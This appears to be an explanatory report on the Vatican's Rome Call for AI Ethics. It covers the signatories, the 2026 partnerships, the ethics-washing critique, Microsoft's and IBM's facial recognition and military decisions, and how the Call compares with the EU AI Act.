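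Religious leaders are the largest group among the signatories that the Foundation and the Vatican have announced by name or number since February 2020. There are 19 of them (Weisz, bin Bayyah, Welby and the sixteen at Hiroshima), compared with eight universities and three large technology companies. Universities may well outnumber religious leaders, since no number was given for the Latin American deans and the Vatican's release on Cisco mentions "countless universities around the world". Academics are also prominent among the endorsers, the individuals who add their own names. Of twenty on the RenAIssance Foundation's *Supporters* page, ten work at universities and eight are Italian.

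No national government is known to have joined Italy's innovation ministry as a signatory. The Foundation has announced none in its press releases since January 2023, and its October 2025 summary of the Call's supporters listed technology companies, FAO, universities, other companies, individuals and religions, but no governments. The Vatican now attributes Italy's signature to "the then Italian government". The absence of other governments is a serious gap because the Call asks for new regulation, which only governments and legislatures can introduce.

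The Call has done better at the United Nations. FAO was an original signatory, and Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Benanti to the UN's advisory body on AI in October 2023. Another member of that body, Jimena Sofia Viveros Alvarez, has endorsed the Call. At Hiroshima, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the Call "embodies the spirit needed for global AI governance". The Call is not UN policy, but these ties have let its supporters present their views to people who advise on that policy.

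The companies best known for building AI are mostly missing from the signatories. Microsoft, which develops AI models and sells them to a mass market, is the main exception. Kahn noted the absence of Google, Amazon and Facebook (now Meta) in 2020, and six years later there is still no announcement that any of them has signed, or that OpenAI or Anthropic has. The Foundation's October 2025 release lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the technology leaders that had signed before Salesforce, and its news list from November 2026 shows no company signing since. The Call therefore has the support of firms that supply chips, networks and business software, but not of most leading AI developers.

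None of the absent companies seems to have explained its absence. Distaste for religion is an unlikely reason for the two newest, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*, a paper on how theologians and engineers approach technology, reports that Anthropic has met Protestant leaders and that its co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the launch of Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Both companies took part in a separate "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable with Hindu, Sikh, Bahá'í, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint leaders, which aimed to agree on universal ethical standards. The Call now competes with other efforts to bring religious leaders and the AI industry together.

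### Partnerships in 2026

After January 2026 the Foundation's announcements were mostly about partnerships and conferences. A three-year agreement with the UN's University for Peace came into force on 1 February. It provides for joint postgraduate teaching, research exchanges and publications, but the partners must still agree on each programme separately, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026). When Ciucci presented the agreement in Rome on 14 March, he also announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and interreligious dialogue. If it attracts students, the programme would be one of the Call's more tangible results in education.

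The Academy, the University for Peace's Rome office and the Pontifical Lateran University then organised AI4Peace, a symposium at the Lateran from 20 to 22 September on using AI to prevent conflict and protect human rights. They intend to repeat it every two years. The RenAIssance Foundation's *AI4Peace 2026* (2026) invited papers on the premise that AI systems are "not ethically neutral artefacts", because choices about design and data have social consequences. The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns* reported that Ciucci delivered a message from Leo XIV, who hoped for a "renewed and widespread commitment" to using innovation for the common good.

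On 16 November the Academy signed a memorandum with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace on the ethics of AI, centred on interreligious dialogue. The two bodies had worked together before, although the RenAIssance Foundation announced the memorandum as "A New Partnership". The Forum had helped to organise the January 2023 signing and the Hiroshima event, and Asharq Al-Awsat reported an earlier memorandum between the two in May 2023, on ethical issues in research and development. The new agreement followed talks in June 2026 with Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, the Forum's secretary-general, who had signed the Call three years before. On 5 December the memorandum was still the latest item on the Foundation's homepage.

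## What a non-binding pledge has changed

Signing the Call creates no legal duty, and it's not entirely clear what moral duty it creates. Signatories promise on the Rome Call website to comply with all six principles, a promise that the 2020 text doesn't contain. But in April 2024 Benanti, the Foundation's scientific director, told Cisco's news site that the Call "is not about evaluation or compliance" and described it as a voluntary "offer of value".

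In practice, Benanti is closer to the truth. Neither the 2020 text nor the website's explanation of it provides for audits, regular reports, complaints or the expulsion of a signatory. A borrower who thinks a signatory's software broke the impartiality principle therefore cannot file a complaint under the Call. IBM (2024) cites its AI Ethics Board as an instrument of "internal governance", but that board answers to IBM, not to the Academy or the other signatories.

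The only known check comes before an organisation signs. Paglia told The Washington Post, in *How Pope Francis became the AI ethicist for tech titans* (2024), that the Chinese technology company Huawei had asked to join and that the Academy refused because it did not really know what the company's leaders thought. His reason concerned the leaders' views rather than what Huawei's products did. A place on the list is evidently worth something, since a large company asked for one.

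### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of voluntary pledges argue that signing one requires little of a company, because nobody checks what it does afterwards, but still gives it a reputation for good behaviour. Lawmakers who believe the industry is behaving well may then delay regulation or regulate less. This is usually called "ethics washing".

Critics of the industry in general have accused companies of using ethics programmes to ward off regulation. Three days after the signing, The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) applied this argument to the Call, concluding that without legal restrictions, trusting the companies to follow the principles "would be an act of blind faith". The critics who made the general accusation, however, had not studied the Call.

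In *AI and Ethics*, AI and Faith's research director compared the Call with more than 30 other statements of principles and objected that it includes no consequences for signatories that break its principles. The director contrasted it with guidelines by a European Commission expert group, which covered auditing, reporting harm and redress for people whom AI treats unjustly. Those guidelines were also voluntary, so the Call's voluntary status does not explain why it lacks similar provisions.

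The Catholic scholars John Slattery and Joseph Vukov made the same complaint in the Jesuit magazine America in early 2025. Their example was Microsoft, which dismissed its entire AI ethics and society team in March 2023, three years after signing and shortly before launching Copilot. In their view, Microsoft "has no one to hold it accountable but itself". Some of this work continued at the company, which still had a chief responsible AI officer in 2024, but Microsoft did not have to justify the dismissals to the Academy or any other signatory.

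The claim that signing requires little of a company is well supported. The three big companies that joined after 2020 said they already agreed with the principles, so they can't have expected to change much. The claim about reputation is also plausible. The Washington Post reported that Microsoft and some other companies seemed eager for the Church's approval while the industry worried about public fears of lost jobs and misinformation.

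There is much less evidence that the Call has held back regulation. None of these critics identifies a law that it replaced or delayed, and the Call itself says that new regulation must be encouraged. The Next Web explained such support by saying that big technology companies had accepted that rules were coming and now hoped to shape them. Kahn reported a similar accusation against the Partnership on AI, an industry group that included Microsoft and IBM. But the Call is poorly suited to shaping rules because it proposes no specific ones.

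The Call's defenders mostly reply that enforcement was never the aim. Paglia wanted a widening movement and said at the launch that he hoped the principles would become "the patrimony of everyone". Roberts observed in his RAND commentary that the Church can't enact regulations outside the Vatican, so a shared language of dignity may be about as much as it can offer. Benanti told Cisco that the best outcome would be for the Call to become unnecessary and disappear without anyone noticing. That outcome would be hard to verify, because a pledge that had achieved nothing could also disappear unnoticed.

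Pegoraro made a stronger claim when Salesforce signed in October 2025, saying that the signing was about "translating ethics into practice", according to the RenAIssance Foundation. But his examples were of what a company with Salesforce's resources could do, such as developing "concrete solutions" for applying the principles, and he did not name a product that any signatory had changed.

### What Microsoft and IBM did after signing

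Smith came closest to naming a change caused by the pledge in 2024, when he told The Washington Post that Microsoft had developed technology that could replicate anyone's voice from a few seconds of speech, "and we chose not to release that". The newspaper presented this as a business decision that the Vatican's views had influenced. Smith is quoted as saying only that the principles were "definitely part of what has helped us" to take a broad-minded approach to AI, not that Microsoft would have released the tool without them. Microsoft could have withheld it because of the risk of fraud alone.

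The same article has a less dramatic example that is better evidence because, unlike Smith's, it links a particular principle to a particular programme. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the Call's emphasis on inclusion had influenced the company's decision to launch a fellowship for researchers and civil society leaders, largely from the Global South. The fellows evaluate the effects of AI and have helped Microsoft test its models in several languages and understand local norms. The programme is modest and the only evidence is the company's word, but it fits the 2020 wording of the inclusion principle, under which everyone should benefit from AI.

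The Call singles out facial recognition for regulation, and IBM and Microsoft both limited their sales of the technology soon after the signing. The timing is consistent with the Call having influenced them, but the explanations given for the decisions are not. On 8 June 2020, just over three months after the signing, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced that the company no longer offered general purpose facial recognition software. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called this the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory uses of the technology. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, reported that three days later Smith said Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights".

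But IBM (2020) made its announcement in a letter to Congress about racial justice and police reform, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. *Why IBM decided to halt all facial recognition development*, from the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center, quotes a passage of the letter that appeals to IBM's own Principles of Trust and Transparency. Microsoft acted a day after Amazon suspended police use of its technology for a year. Amazon had not signed the Call, which suggests that public pressure was enough to move a company without it. Microsoft had also been cautious before the protests. On the day of the signing, Kahn reported that the company had already said it would never sell the technology for government surveillance.

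Both promises were also narrower than they sounded. Microsoft did not supply facial recognition to any US police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), so it gave up only future sales. FedScoop reported that when an interviewer asked Smith for a firm answer about federal law enforcement, he promised only that Microsoft would not provide the technology in situations that led to bias against minorities and women.

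IBM had limited its promise to "general purpose" software, a limit that mattered in July 2023, when the UK's Home Office (2023) published its award of a Biometrics Matcher Platform contract to IBM. The contract was worth £54.7 million and covered facial recognition for immigration controls, passports, visas and police investigations, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear*. Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, described the deal as a return to a market that IBM had said it was leaving over human rights concerns. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, was particularly worried about the technology's use in immigration enforcement. An IBM spokesperson replied that the work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment on facial recognition", according to WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty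 International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023).

IBM's defence depends on what "general purpose" means. Critics thought that comparing one face with many others broke the promise, but a system built for a single government department is arguably not general purpose. The Call has no independent body that could have examined the contract and given an opinion. IBM publicly renewed its commitment to the Call six months before the award and again a year after it.

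Microsoft's military work is harder to judge against the Call, because the Call does not mention weapons. In 2020 Kahn suggested that some possible Pentagon uses of Microsoft's cloud, such as running drones for targeted killings, "might not sit easily" with the Vatican's principles. The Pentagon cancelled Microsoft's cloud contract in 2021 and later divided its replacement among four companies, including Microsoft.

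Microsoft restricted one military customer's access to its services in 2025. In August, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's Azure cloud as part of a surveillance system in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review, found preliminary evidence supporting the reports and disabled some cloud and AI services, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The New Arab adds that a dozen Microsoft employees had been fired or arrested after protests over the company's role in the war.

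Smith did not credit the Call for this decision. He cited Microsoft's terms of service and its refusal to help with mass surveillance of civilians, a principle he said the company had insisted on for more than two decades. Journalists exposed the problem, and the terms of service gave Microsoft a way to act. The decision may have had limited effect. According to the Guardian article quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the agency seems to have moved its data out of the country where Microsoft held it within days of the Guardian's report, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

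### Turning principles into design

A company that sincerely wanted to put the Call into practice would also face technical problems. In *Beyond Algorethics*, the computer scientist Octavian Machidon examines these problems in recommender systems, which choose the next video, post or product to show someone. He argues that engineers need a clear moral target, but cultures disagree about what it should be. Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, has proposed aiming for values with broad and stable support. Machidon objects that ideas of fairness vary between cultures, so systems built on consensus could behave inconsistently across regions. Consulting a wide range of people helps, but it does not settle which value should take priority when two conflict.

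There is also no standard way to evaluate whether a finished recommender system is ethical. Adding the missing audit would therefore be harder than the critics imply, because an auditor would first have to decide what to measure. Machidon suggests some possible measures, such as how much control users have and how varied their recommendations are.

Machidon's deeper objection is to algorethics itself, which he considers necessary but inadequate, partly because a recommender system already reduces a person to a profile of measurable behaviour. He sees that reduction as part of the harm, so he thinks expressing values as numbers too, as Benanti proposed, can only partly address it.

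He thinks some design changes would help, such as adding variety and randomness to recommendations or letting users choose between recommendation models. But he expects social media platforms to resist safeguards that reduce engagement, because their business depends on engagement, so he wants legislators to require such safeguards.

### Transparency in law

Unlike the Rome Call, the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is legally binding. Its transparency rules depend on the type of system, and it classes credit scoring as a high-risk use.

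| | Rome Call | EU AI Act, for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Signatories, by their own promise | Suppliers that sell the system in the EU and banks that use it there |
| What they must do | Make AI systems "understandable to all" | Suppliers must enable banks to interpret the results, and banks must tell applicants that they use the system |
| When this applies | From signing | From 2 December 2027 |
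| Maximum fine | None | 15 million euros or, for larger companies, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher |

When a decision significantly affects someone, the Act also gives them the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of its main elements. This is close to the Call's duty of explanation, but the idea is older than the Call. Since 2018, EU data protection law has entitled people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions.

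On paper, the Call is broader, since it covers every AI system and every person, whereas the Act imposes these duties only on certain uses and exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a few days beforehand an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One rule that did take effect in August 2026 requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, a request already made in the Call six years earlier.

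There is no evidence that the Call led to any of this. The European Commission published its plans for regulating AI in a white paper in the same month as the signing, too early for the Call to have inspired them. The Call may have had more influence on the G7 group of large economies. The Washington Post reported that it had informed the group's discussions about an AI code of conduct. In June 2024 the G7's leaders announced a label for companies that follow guidelines on reporting and monitoring risks. These guidelines are also voluntary, but they include reporting, which the Call lacks.

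Italy, whose innovation minister signed the Call, passed its own AI law in September 2025. The law builds on the EU's AI Act and shares several principles with the Call, including transparency, security and non-discrimination, but it does not appear to cite the Call. Any influence more likely came through Benanti, who by 2024 had become a major figure in Italian AI policy. The Vatican can make binding rules only in Vatican City, which published its first AI law in December 2024. Slattery and Vukov noted in the magazine *America* that this law echoed parts of the EU's act.

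Some Catholic leaders now doubt that ethical codes are enough. Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, predicted in May 2026 that if the Church wrote such a code, profit-driven technology giants would "manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it", according to Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026). He was talking about codes in general and did not name the Call. His main remedy was a change in the human heart rather than law.

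A week later, the day Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* came out, Pegoraro linked the two texts and said that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today", as quoted in Rome Call's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026). He is right that the two texts share a concern for human dignity and for people's responsibility for what machines do. But Leo also asks for independent oversight of algorithms in the encyclical, and the Academy has not announced any for the Call's signatories.
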